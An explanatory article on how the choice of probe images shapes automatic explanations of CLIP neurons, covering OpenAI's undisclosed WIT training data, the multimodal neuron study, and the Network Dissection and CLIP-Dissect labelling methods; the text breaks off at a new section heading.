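# Choosing probe images to explain CLIP neurons when the training data is undisclosed

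## What is a neuron explanation, and why does it depend on the images shown?

A neuron explanation is a short description, usually a word or phrase, of what makes one neuron in a trained neural network respond. To explain a neuron in an image network, researchers run many pictures, called probe images, through the network from a collection called the probe set. They record how strongly the neuron responds to each picture and look for what the pictures with the strongest responses have in common. A wrong description can do harm. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) imagine a chest X-ray model that bases a pneumonia prediction on a neuron labeled "lung opacity". If the neuron actually responds to markings particular to one hospital, the label will mislead the clinician who relies on it.

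CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021 to connect images with text. OpenAI published trained CLIP models, so anyone can feed them images and see how each neuron responds. It did not release the training data, a set of 400 million image-text pairs called WebImageText (WIT).

### How CLIP learned

Many earlier vision models learned to sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. CLIP learned by matching pictures with the text that came with them on the web. Researchers call this contrastive training, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes it roughly as follows.

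1. Take a batch of N pictures with their N captions. One network, the image encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers.
2. A second network, the text encoder, does the same for each caption. A further learned step brings both lists to the same length, so that a picture and a caption become directly comparable.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption. It is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Of the N × N scores, N belong to true pairs and N² − N to mismatches.
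4. Adjust both encoders so that the scores of true pairs go up and the scores of mismatches go down.

The penalty that drives the adjustment has a simple form. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of picture i and caption j, multiplied by a learned scale factor. The penalty for picture i is then

> −log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

which is small when the picture's own caption scores far above the rest of the batch. Each caption gets the same treatment against all the pictures, and the training averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a single step compares more than a billion combinations, of which 32,768 are right.

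CLIP can lower this penalty by recognising anything in a picture that helps to pick out its caption. On the web, that includes celebrities, brands, comic-book characters and words printed in the picture. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that people who caption pictures online draw on cultural knowledge, so recognising objects and scenes is often not enough. CLIP's neurons can therefore respond to things that have no ImageNet category.

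### Neurons and activations

In the simplest kind of network, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is called the neuron's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which produce a sum of 0.666. The function in this example turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is also 0.666.

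CLIP's image encoder applies the same neuron to many parts of a picture, so a neuron can have many activations for one picture. OpenAI trained CLIP models with two encoder designs. Five models use a ResNet, a convolutional network in which each unit is a filter that slides across the picture and produces a grid of numbers, one per position. Most work on explanations uses "neuron" for the whole filter, also known as a channel, though some researchers use it for a single position in the grid. The other three models use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers (a token), and adds one extra token that collects the final output. All the tokens then pass through alternating layers, some of which mix information between tokens while others, the MLP layers, process each token separately. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons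 in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) defines a neuron as one hidden unit of an MLP layer, which has one activation for every token.

To rank pictures, researchers usually need one number per picture, so they pool the grid or the tokens. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a method for labelling neurons automatically, takes the mean over positions, while other methods take the maximum. This choice can change the ranking. Suppose a grid has 49 positions. A small spider in one corner of a picture produces 49 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, while a faint web-like texture across a second picture produces 2 everywhere. The mean ranks the texture first (2 against 1), and the maximum ranks the spider first (49 against 2). *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids pooling by ranking positions instead of pictures, so one picture can appear several times among the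 strongest responses.

After pooling, a neuron is a function f that takes an image and returns a number. What follows also applies when f is not a single physical unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, allow f to be any function of the input that returns one number, including a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, with few active at once.

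A neuron may respond to pictures that look nothing alike. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in an ImageNet classifier that responds to several types of ball. Each type is a facet of the neuron, and the word "ball" describes them all. Another neuron in the same network responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to unrelated things, but whether things are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. Gandelsman and colleagues give ships and cars as an example of polysemantic behaviour in CLIP, though both could be described as vehicles.

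Different facets of a feature can also appear at different activation levels. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses generated images to examine one feature across its activation levels. At lower levels, the images show green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. At the highest levels, they always contain a tennis ball, but the surroundings vary. An explanation based only on the highest-level images would therefore mention the tennis ball but omit the court.

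### Found images and made images

Probe images come from two sources. Researchers can search an existing collection for the images that activate a neuron most, called top-activating images. They can also generate an image, called a feature visualisation, by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. In symbols, they look for the image x that maximises the activation f(x), within some limit on what x may be.

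Olah and colleagues describe a tradeoff between searching a dataset for images that activate a neuron and generating such images by optimisation. A search returns varied images and can cover the whole range from weak to strong activation, but real images contain things that merely accompany whatever the neuron detects. Optimisation can separate what activates the neuron from what usually appears alongside it, but it tends to return one extreme example. Without constraints, it also fills the image with fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but doesn't resemble anything recognisable. Researchers suppress the noise by penalising it, by requiring the image to still activate the neuron after small shifts and rotations, or by generating the image with a model that has learned what real images look like. If that model is strong enough, optimisation resembles a search through the images the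 model learned from. Optimisation therefore still involves choosing which images to show, partly through the choice of constraint.

Both kinds of image are inputs to the network, and neither is related to a "linear probe". Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced that term in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* for a small classifier trained on a layer's activations, for instance to test whether they contain enough information to tell dogs from cats.

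### Choosing a label

Most automatic methods turn activations into words by picking from a list. Yan and colleagues write the task in a form that covers many of them:

> chosen label = the c in C that maximises sim(f, c; D)

Here f is the neuron, D is the probe set, and C is the concept set, the list of candidate labels. By default, CLIP-Dissect uses the 20,000 most common English words as C. Each candidate c is a function that takes a picture and returns the probability that the concept is present, as judged by human annotators or another model. The method uses sim to measure how well each c agrees with f on the pictures in D, then keeps the best candidate.

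Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six probe images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron fires for the first three. Intersection over union measures how well a concept matches the neuron by dividing the number of images where the neuron fires and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these holds. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33, so "pet" is the best explanation. Without the cat image, "dog" also scores 1, and the remaining five images can't distinguish it from "pet". If the set includes the cat but not the bear, monkey and flamingo, "animal" ties with "pet" instead, even though the neuron is the same.

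D also determines which activations count as high. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) defines a neuron's activation distribution as the set of its activations over the probe dataset, and many methods call an activation high when it falls in the top few per cent of that distribution. Under these methods, some activations count as high even if the probe dataset contains nothing the neuron was tuned to.

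A larger probe set solves only part of this problem. Yan and colleagues prove a bound on how far scores on D can differ from scores over the whole distribution that D samples. For plain accuracy, with 20,000 candidate labels and 10,000 pictures, their formula puts every score within about 0.026 of its true value with 95 per cent probability. But the bound assumes that the pictures are drawn independently from that distribution. Ten million wildlife photographs would show very precisely how a neuron behaves on wildlife, but not how it behaves on other images.

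The discussion so far concerns what activates a neuron, and a label chosen by the formula above does not describe how the neuron affects CLIP's output. Gandelsman and colleagues study that effect by following it through the later layers, and find that it is significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images.

### One neuron, three labels

Suppose a CLIP neuron fires only for Spider-Man, spiders and the written word "spider", much like a real neuron that OpenAI reported in 2021. Suppose also that no picture contains more than one of these, and that the concept set has one label for each. Three researchers each probe the neuron with 1,000 pictures of a different kind, and a fourth uses all of their pictures.

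| Probe set | Pictures that fire the neuron | Winning label | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 20 | spider | 1 |
| Comic panels | 60 | Spider-Man | 1 |
| Signs | 5 | the written word "spider" | 1 |
| All 3,000 pictures | 85 | Spider-Man | 0.71 |

The first three researchers all get a perfect score, so they can't tell from it that each has found only one of three facets. Pooling helps the fourth a little, since a score of 0.71 shows that the label misses part of what the neuron responds to. But the winning label now depends on the mix of images. With 200 spiders among the wildlife photographs instead of 20, "spider" would win. A broader candidate such as "anything to do with spiders or Spider-Man" would score 1 on the pooled set if C included it, but on the wildlife photographs alone it would only tie with "spider".

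*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar case in a real network, Google's language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date and described an event. In a sample of novels, they fitted neither description. The neurons examined in the paper showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

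Their control experiment is more worrying. Annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons), and 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 directions), and BERT's sentence representations may cluster in ways that CLIP's image representations do not. Still, in this experiment, a clear pattern among the top examples was not evidence that the neuron was special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes from the study that testing a description on another collection can show that it was a product of the first, but whether the model uses the neuron as described is a separate, causal question.

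### The missing training images

The same limit applies to attempts to map a whole layer at once. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) passed a million ImageNet training images through a classifier and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a plane, with similar ones close together, and drew a feature visualisation for each cell of a grid laid over it. They warn that such an atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled images, so it omits anything the network can detect that none of those images contains. Sample size mattered less to them than drawing the sample from the distribution one wants to know about, and 100,000 activations were often enough. They sampled the network's training set because they wanted to know what it had learned to recognise.

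Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that labels change with the probe set, and they advise probing any model with data distributed like its training data. Bağcı and colleagues leave the choice to the user and the task, but they note that the probe set "defines the potential concepts that can be extracted", and they name ImageNet as a common choice. Researchers can follow the advice exactly for a classifier trained on ImageNet, because its training images are public, but those outside OpenAI cannot follow it for CLIP because they do not have the training images.

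## What is known about CLIP's training data, and how did OpenAI probe its neurons?

OpenAI published an outline of how it collected WIT. Several of its researchers studied CLIP's neurons with held-out images from the same source, which nobody outside the company could do.

### How OpenAI built WIT

Radford and colleagues built WIT because they thought the public collections of captioned images were too small or too poorly captioned. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, which had crowd-sourced captions, contained about 100,000 training photos each. YFCC100M had 100 million photos from Flickr, but many of its "titles" were automatic file names and many of its "descriptions" were camera settings. After the researchers removed photos without a natural-language title or description in English, 15 million remained.

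For WIT they started from words and went looking for pictures.

1. They compiled a list of 500,000 search queries. It began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They added two-word phrases whose words occur together unusually often, the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and any entries in WordNet that were still missing. WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning, and ImageNet takes its categories from it.
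2. They searched the internet for image-text pairs whose text contained one of the queries.
3. They kept at most 20,000 pairs for any one query, so that popular subjects would not swamp the rest.

To choose the two-word phrases, they used a measure called pointwise mutual information:

> PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often the two words occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. "San Francisco" scores high because "Francisco" seldom appears without "San", while "the car" scores low because "the" appears next to almost everything.

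With 500,000 queries, the cap of 20,000 pairs per query would have allowed 10 billion pairs. WIT has 400 million, an average of 800 per query. If each pair counted towards only one query, at most 20,000 queries (4 per cent of the list) could have reached the cap. The others contributed as many pairs as the search found, which could be a handful or thousands. The cap therefore made WIT more balanced than the web, but still far from even.

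*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), a critical study of image-text collections, quotes OpenAI's model card, a short public document about CLIP. According to the card, the data came from "crawling a handful of websites" and from existing datasets such as YFCC100M, with a large portion coming from the crawl. The study also quotes one of WIT's creators, who explained on GitHub that the text for an image was usually its title followed by its description, a sentence or two in all. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* adds that OpenAI collected the data in 2019 and filtered it to be English.

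### What the outline leaves open

The query list gives outsiders a fair idea of the subjects in CLIP's training data. It covers WordNet, which includes the names of ImageNet's categories, and the celebrities, brands and fictional characters that people looked up on Wikipedia. Anyone could build a similar list from public sources.

The pictures are much harder to reconstruct, because the queries matched only the text. A caption with the word "spider" could belong to a photograph of a spider, a Spider-Man poster, a sports car or a card game. In the earlier Spider-Man example, the winning label depended on how many pictures of each kind were in the probe set. OpenAI has not published the proportions of each kind of picture for any of its queries.

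OpenAI also did not name the websites it crawled. The model card mentions a "handful of websites", which suggests fewer sources than the CLIP paper's "variety of publicly available sources". The difference matters because a crawl dominated by online shops would contain many objects on plain white backgrounds, while a crawl of news sites would contain many politicians at lecterns. It is also unclear how much of WIT came from YFCC100M. If OpenAI used only the 15 million photos that passed its English filter, they make up less than 4 per cent of WIT.

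CLIP learned some foreign words despite the English filter. Goh and colleagues found a "positivity" neuron that responds to pictures of the words "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat". A filter on captions would not remove foreign words in the pictures, and some foreign captions may have slipped through. The researchers found no case of CLIP connecting a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, although it recognises many of these scripts and associates them with regions. A probe set with only English signs would miss part of what the positivity neuron responds to.

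Because of when the data was collected, photographs taken after 2019 may show events and people absent from CLIP's training data. Such photographs can still activate a neuron, but the neuron can't have learned to detect an event that was not in the data.

WIT is also the abbreviation for an unrelated public dataset, the Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset. Having that dataset does not help anyone recover CLIP's training images.

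Later developers of similar models have often withheld their data too. Birhane and colleagues group CLIP with ALIGN, a Google model trained on more than a billion web images and their alt text (the description that a web page stores for an image). In 2025, Google released its SigLIP 2 encoder, trained on an in-house collection called WebLI, and Meta released its Perception Encoder, trained on billions of web image-text pairs selected by a procedure it has described. Neither company released the training pairs with its encoder. Meta's description helps others assemble similar images, but it doesn't give them a sample of the actual training images.

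### What OpenAI's researchers looked at

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* had eight authors, including Alec Radford, who developed CLIP. They examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models. They focused mostly on RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet with 2,560 neurons in that layer.

OpenAI's researchers used three kinds of picture to get a first idea of what a neuron responds to: feature visualisations, top-activating images from a dataset, and English words drawn as images. They first noticed the Spider-Man neuron by looking at top-activating images. Feature visualisation worked poorly on the largest CLIP models, and the researchers could not explain why. Neurons with several facets needed a version of the method that steers the image towards a theme such as faces or logos.

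The word pictures were the simplest of the three. The researchers drew a word as black text on a white background, fed the picture to the encoder and recorded each neuron's activation. Outsiders can make the same pictures because this test needs no training images.

It also let Goh and colleagues estimate how common regional neurons are across a whole layer. They compiled a list of geographic words, including the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, the related adjectives, and currencies. In RN50x4, the top five words were all geographic for 64 neurons (2.5 per cent). This count misses neurons that respond to words with a less direct link to a place, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany, so they grouped neurons by how many of their top five words were geographic and estimated what share of each group was regional. They estimated that about 4 per cent of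 all neurons were regional, or as much as 8 per cent under a looser definition.

The researchers also tested region neurons on world maps. Many fire for the right part of the map, even one without labels. But a neuron might fire weakly for part of a map by accident, so the researchers looked for the same response on several maps and for matching responses to place names. Neurons for small areas such as New York may not respond to a world map at all, so a map test alone would undercount them.

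The researchers checked a sample of 50 neurons and judged 76 per cent interpretable. Another 18 per cent were polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6 per cent remained unexplained. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share judged interpretable is wide, from 64 to 88 per cent.

The 76 per cent figure probably has a bigger problem than sampling error. The researchers made the judgements themselves, and they did not report the same count for random directions, a control that was very revealing in the BERT study. They wrote that individual neurons seemed more interpretable than random directions, but called this their "qualitative experience". The figure is best read as the share of neurons for which informed people could find a convincing description.

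Some of the polysemantic neurons have odd combinations of facets. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The researchers called such neurons "conjoined" because the concepts seem to overlap superficially, such as in spelling, but otherwise have little in common. They could not rule out coincidence. A probe set of photographs without any writing could show both halves of a conjoined neuron but not the link between them.

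A list of neuron labels also doesn't cover everything CLIP can recognise. Staff at OpenAI noticed that CLIP often identified their personal photos as San Francisco, and sometimes got the neighbourhood right. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and they suspect that CLIP spreads the information over many neurons.

Because some neurons responded to words as well as objects, the researchers tested whether adding text to a photograph would change how CLIP classified it. One neuron responded to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. Another responded to waste containers, necklaces and words such as "trash". The researchers pasted matching text onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs of other things, covering 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels, and classified them with a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations. It labelled 95.4 per cent of the photographs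 as waste containers when "trash" was added, and 36.4 per cent as piggy banks when dollar signs were added. Examining the neurons had therefore produced testable predictions. However, adding text changes the activations of many neurons at once, so the experiment does not show how much of each effect came through the waste-container or piggy-bank neuron.

### From weak to strong activation

For three neurons, Goh and colleagues examined images across the whole range of activation, not just the top-activating ones. They plotted the share of images at each activation level that belonged to each category, such as "flag" or "political figure", and called these conditional probability plots.

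To make a plot, the researchers needed images at every activation level. They divided the range between the neuron's lowest and highest activation into equal intervals, then ran through a validation set of images from the same distribution as the training data until they had a fixed number for each interval. Very strong and very weak activations are rare, so the researchers had to check millions of images to fill the intervals at the extremes.

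A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. This matters because someone who knows an image scored high may look harder for a connection with the expected concept. The labeller still chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind, and one author, Nick Cammarata, made all three plots and labelled more than 1,500 images for them. Another person with different categories might have noticed other patterns.

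The plots measure activation in standard deviations from zero, since the raw numbers have no natural scale. They use the activation before the step that turns negative values into zero, so they show which images push a neuron up or down. Values of 30 standard deviations would practically never occur in a bell-shaped distribution, but these neurons' activations have much thicker tails, so very strong responses do occur, though rarely.

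| Neuron | Strong activation | Weaker activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Donald Trump, including caricatures and effigies | Associates such as Mike Pence | Some musicians, Fortnite, civil rights activists, rainbow flags |
| Africa | Flags, country names and other national symbols | Mostly people's apparent ethnicity | Other countries' symbols, military vehicles, handguns |
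| Mental illness | Words such as "depression" and "therapy" | Sad or stressed faces, drugs | Exercise, sports and music events |

The Trump neuron comes closest to fitting a one-word label. Cammarata and his colleagues labelled about 650 images for it, and more than 90 per cent of those that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump. At lower activations, the neuron responds to people who worked with him and to political slogans and symbols. "Trump" describes its strongest activations well, but "Trump and his political circle" would better describe the full range.

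The Africa neuron is harder to interpret because the dominant category among its more than 400 labelled images changes between medium and strong activation. At high levels, the images mostly show flags, country names and similar national symbols, including maps, television networks and mobile phone companies. At medium levels, which are far more common, the neuron seems to respond mostly to ethnicity. The researchers suggest that this is because flags, though rarer, are much stronger evidence of where a photo was taken than a person's appearance, which is visible in any picture of people.

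In typical use, most of this neuron's activity would come from pictures of people, but someone explaining it from its top 20 images would probably call it a detector of African national symbols. Anyone checking CLIP for racial bias would need to know that it responds to pictures of people, and would not learn this from the top 20 images.

Even with hundreds of images, the researchers did not entirely settle on a name for the neuron. They call it the East Africa neuron in the text, but the caption to its plot says it responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", the name of a West African country. They also looked at two other Africa neurons and suspected interesting differences between them, but wrote that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the subtleties, which limited what they could learn from the images.

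### What the plots cannot show

A conditional probability plot shows precision: of the images that activate a neuron to a certain level, how many belong to the category? It does not show recall: of all the images in the category, how many activate the neuron? Bayes' rule connects the two. For a category c and an activation threshold t,

> P(f(x) > t | c) = P(c | f(x) > t) × P(f(x) > t) / P(c)

The left side is recall, and the first term on the right is precision. Converting between them requires P(c), the share of all images that belong to the category. For rare categories, this share is tiny and hard to estimate from a few hundred labelled images.

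Suppose a validation set has 10 million images, of which 1,000 show a particular politician. A neuron fires strongly for 105 images, and 100 of these show the politician. Its precision is 95 per cent, so the plot looks excellent, but its recall is only 10 per cent because it misses the other 900 pictures. If those 900 lie near zero activation among 9 million other images, they make up 0.01 per cent of the images there. Someone who labels 50 images from that interval has about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing even one of them.

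Goh and colleagues recognised this problem and sometimes chose a category first, then measured the neurons' activations on images of it from Google Images. They considered a popular image search good enough because the neurons responded to high-level subjects, but warned that such a sample may not be representative.

In one test, OpenAI's researchers searched for pictures of 11 well-known people by adding "giving a speech at a microphone" to each name. The shared phrase kept the settings similar, so differences in activation were more likely to come from the person. The researchers removed photos that did not show the person's face clearly and recorded the median activation for each person. This selection favours ordinary, recognisable photographs and leaves out cartoons, merchandise and crowd scenes. It therefore allows a good comparison between people, but gives a poor estimate of how the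 neuron responds to everything connected with any one of them.

In the Trump plot, the researchers were surprised that images related to Black and gay rights consistently produced strong negative activations, but the labelled sample had only four such images. To get more examples, they also searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each without looking at the activations first. Most of these images had activations about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Rainbow flags and photos of Martin Luther King Jr. were at least 4 below, while a picture of several Black teenagers raising their fists was only 2.5 below.

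The researchers had not planned to test civil rights images on a Trump neuron. They came across the topic by sampling images from the validation set by activation level and looking at the results. An image search can't replace this step, because it requires knowing what to search for. Once the researchers knew, public images were enough to confirm the pattern, and an outsider could have done that part just as well.

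### What outsiders have

For a time, researchers outside OpenAI could look up CLIP's neurons in OpenAI Microscope, a website with pictures for every neuron in several well-known vision models. At launch, the site covered eight or nine models (the announcement gives both numbers), and OpenAI added CLIP later. OpenAI built the site so that people could check each other's claims. Anyone who read that a neuron detected cars could follow a link and see its pictures within seconds, without using hundreds of hours of computing time to produce them.

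In March 2021, OpenAI published feature visualisations, dataset examples and text visualisations for every neuron in CLIP RN50x4. The researchers made the text visualisations by using CLIP's text encoder to search for the string of text that best matched each neuron.

The dataset examples came from public collections. Birhane and colleagues report that the Microscope page for neuron 1543, which responds to pornographic images, showed top-activating images from datasets such as ImageNet and YFCC. In their screenshot, a caption directly above the heading "ImageNet" describes the examples as pieces of images "from the training dataset". That description fits the ImageNet classifiers on the site, but OpenAI did not train CLIP on the ImageNet training set. A visitor could easily have mistaken these images for CLIP's own training data.

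In a master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) reported in August 2025 that the original Microscope was no longer available and built a replacement site for the same layer of RN50x4. The accompanying *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* has up to 100 top-activating images for each of the 2,560 neurons, taken from ImageNet's training and validation sets. Each image's file name gives its rank and activation. The site also has one feature visualisation per neuron, a heatmap of where in the picture the neuron responds, and basic statistics about its activations.

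This tool is useful, and it may be all a researcher needs for a neuron that detects dogs or mushrooms. But it differs greatly from OpenAI's own study. ImageNet's 1,000-category collection has about 1.3 million images, so the top 100 are fewer than one in 10,000. They don't show medium activations, where the Africa neuron behaves differently. Sampling more images from further down the ImageNet ranking would help show them.

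It would not help with subjects that ImageNet lacks. ImageNet's photographs date from 2012 or earlier, before Trump's first presidential campaign, and its categories are mostly objects and animals. The highest-ranked ImageNet pictures for the Trump neuron may therefore activate it far less than other images would. They would still come first in the list and appear to be what the neuron responds to most. The ranking alone would not reveal the error without an image from the true top of the neuron's range for comparison.

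Even a sample from the right distribution can be too small to include the kind of image that activates a neuron most strongly. If one in 2 million WIT images is of this kind, a random sample of 1.3 million WIT images would have only about an even chance of including one.

Researchers can also use a public collection that more closely resembles the web. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) explained 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of a smaller CLIP model, ResNet-50, using a million images from LAION-400M, a public set of image-text pairs from web pages. It counted each neuron's 100 highest activations as strong. Its descriptions were more specific than those of an earlier method, MILAN, which had labelled 168 of the 512 neurons as "text". Those neurons may well respond to text, but giving them all the same label doesn't show how they differ. A million web images cover far more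 of CLIP's subjects than ImageNet does, though OpenAI's researchers went through a larger sample, numbering in the millions, to fill their extreme intervals.

Outsiders can also start from a concept and collect images for it, as OpenAI's researchers did with Google Images. Bocini tested ten neurons this way, including the Trump neuron, number 89 in the layer. For each concept, he collected images from the web (30 by default), checked them by hand, and compared the neuron's activations for them with its activations for other images. Neuron 89 activated far more for Trump pictures, with the two averages 8.36 within-group standard deviations apart.

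Bocini converted such gaps into a selectivity score between 0.5 and 1 for neurons that favour the concept. Under simple assumptions, the score is the probability that a random image of the concept activates the neuron more than a random image of something else. To three decimal places, nine of the ten neurons, including the Trump neuron, scored 1.000, and the other scored 0.999. Bocini points out that when every neuron scores this high, the score can't be used to distinguish a good label from a slightly worse one.

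This is partly because of how he chose the neurons. He took some from earlier studies and screened others by comparing their responses to concept images and control images, so they had in effect already passed a similar test. The result does confirm, with images that OpenAI did not select, that neuron 89 responds strongly to Trump. It shows much less about what else the neuron responds to, because Bocini compared only the subjects he thought to collect.

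## How do methods turn real images into a label for a neuron?

Someone still has to name what a neuron's top-activating images have in common. A single layer can have thousands of neurons, so researchers have automated the naming. The methods differ in where they get the words for their labels, and the source of those words determines what the probe set must contain.

### Comparing responses with outlines drawn by people

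*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the parts of an image where a neuron responds with outlines that people had drawn. Its probe set, Broden, combines several older collections. The labels cover objects, scenes, object parts, materials, textures and colours, and most of them mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
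2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its picture and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask, M(x).
4. Compare M(x) with the human-drawn mask L(x) for each concept, and keep the concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU).

> IoU = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

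The bars count pixels, and the sums run over the whole probe set. Suppose it has three pictures, and the concept is "wheel".

| Picture | Neuron's mask | Wheel mask | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |

The IoU is 500 / 2,500, or 0.2. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so this neuron qualifies. The cutoff is lenient, because two masks of equal area can meet it when only about 8 per cent of each mask overlaps the other.

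The fixed threshold also limits which concepts can become a neuron's label. The neuron's mask always covers about 0.5 per cent of the pixels. If a concept covers more than 12.5 per cent of them, its IoU can't exceed 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04, even if the neuron never fires outside it. A concept that covers less than 0.02 per cent can't exceed 0.04 either. The exact limits vary because the method skips pictures without labels of the concept's kind. A neuron's label therefore depends partly on how much of the probe set each concept fills.

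In a test on AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters judged labels for neurons that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. The method did worse there because Broden had too few colours and textures to describe what those neurons detect.

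Bau and colleagues also ran a control that was missing from OpenAI's count of interpretable CLIP neurons. They replaced the 256 neurons of one AlexNet layer with random mixtures of those neurons that carried the same information, and the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80 per cent. In that network, at least, single neurons matched Broden's concepts far better than random mixtures did.

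Broden is a poor fit for CLIP because a neuron can't score well on a concept that Broden lacks, and none of its six kinds of label covers celebrities, comic-book characters or the meaning of a written word. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron would get either no label or a wrong one. A later version of Network Dissection takes its masks from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically. People no longer have to draw the outlines by hand, but the labels can only include concepts the segmentation model learned.

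Other methods measure agreement differently, and the choice of measure can change whether a label seems to fit. In one simulation, Yan and colleagues use a concept that appears in 0.1 per cent of pictures and a neuron that fires for 5 per cent of pictures, including nine-tenths of those that show the concept. Recall is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.95, which both look high, but IoU and precision are only about 0.02 because the neuron fires mostly for pictures without the concept.

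### Matching a neuron to words through CLIP

CLIP-Dissect uses no outlines or other labels, so its probe set can be any collection of pictures. The user supplies a separate list of candidate words. Oikarinen and Weng describe three steps.

1. Run the pictures and the words through CLIP's two encoders and compute the similarity of every picture with every word.
2. Run the same pictures through the network under study and record the neuron's pooled activation for each.
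3. Choose the word whose similarities across the pictures best match the neuron's activations.

A word can win even if no probe picture shows what it means, because only the pattern of similarities has to match.

Most of the method's success depends on how the third step measures the match between two patterns. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where the right label for each neuron is the name of its category. Using the 1,000 category names as candidates and ImageNet's validation pictures as the probe set, they labelled 15.9 per cent of neurons correctly with cosine similarity and 95 per cent with SoftWPMI, their preferred measure. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to the many pictures that barely activate the neuron.

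SoftWPMI uses only the 100 top-activating images. With the settings in their experiments, the score of a word t is

> score(t) = Σₓ log [1 − w(x) (1 − p(t | x))] − log p(t)

Here p(t | x) is the probability CLIP assigns to the word t for picture x. The weight w(x) falls from 0.998 for the top picture to 0.97 for the hundredth. The last term penalises words that also fit the top pictures of other neurons in the layer.

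The weights make the method tolerant of odd images. A word loses 6.2 points if CLIP gives it zero probability for the top image, and 3.5 points if CLIP does so for the hundredth. If the weights were exactly 1, a single such image would rule the word out. This tolerance helps when a few stray images get into the top 100, but it also means that a word can be chosen as the label even when a minority of the top images show a different facet of the neuron.

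CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. But CLIP-Dissect compares words with whole pictures and ignores where in the picture the neuron responds, so it can name an object when the neuron detects one of that object's features. It gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes, and it missed another neuron's preference for white backgrounds.

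In a larger test, crowd workers rated how well CLIP-Dissect's labels matched each neuron's top ten images, giving an average of 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Words picked at random from the list scored 2.61 in a smaller check, so a rating slightly above the middle of the scale is weak evidence that a label fits.

### Describing the top images in language

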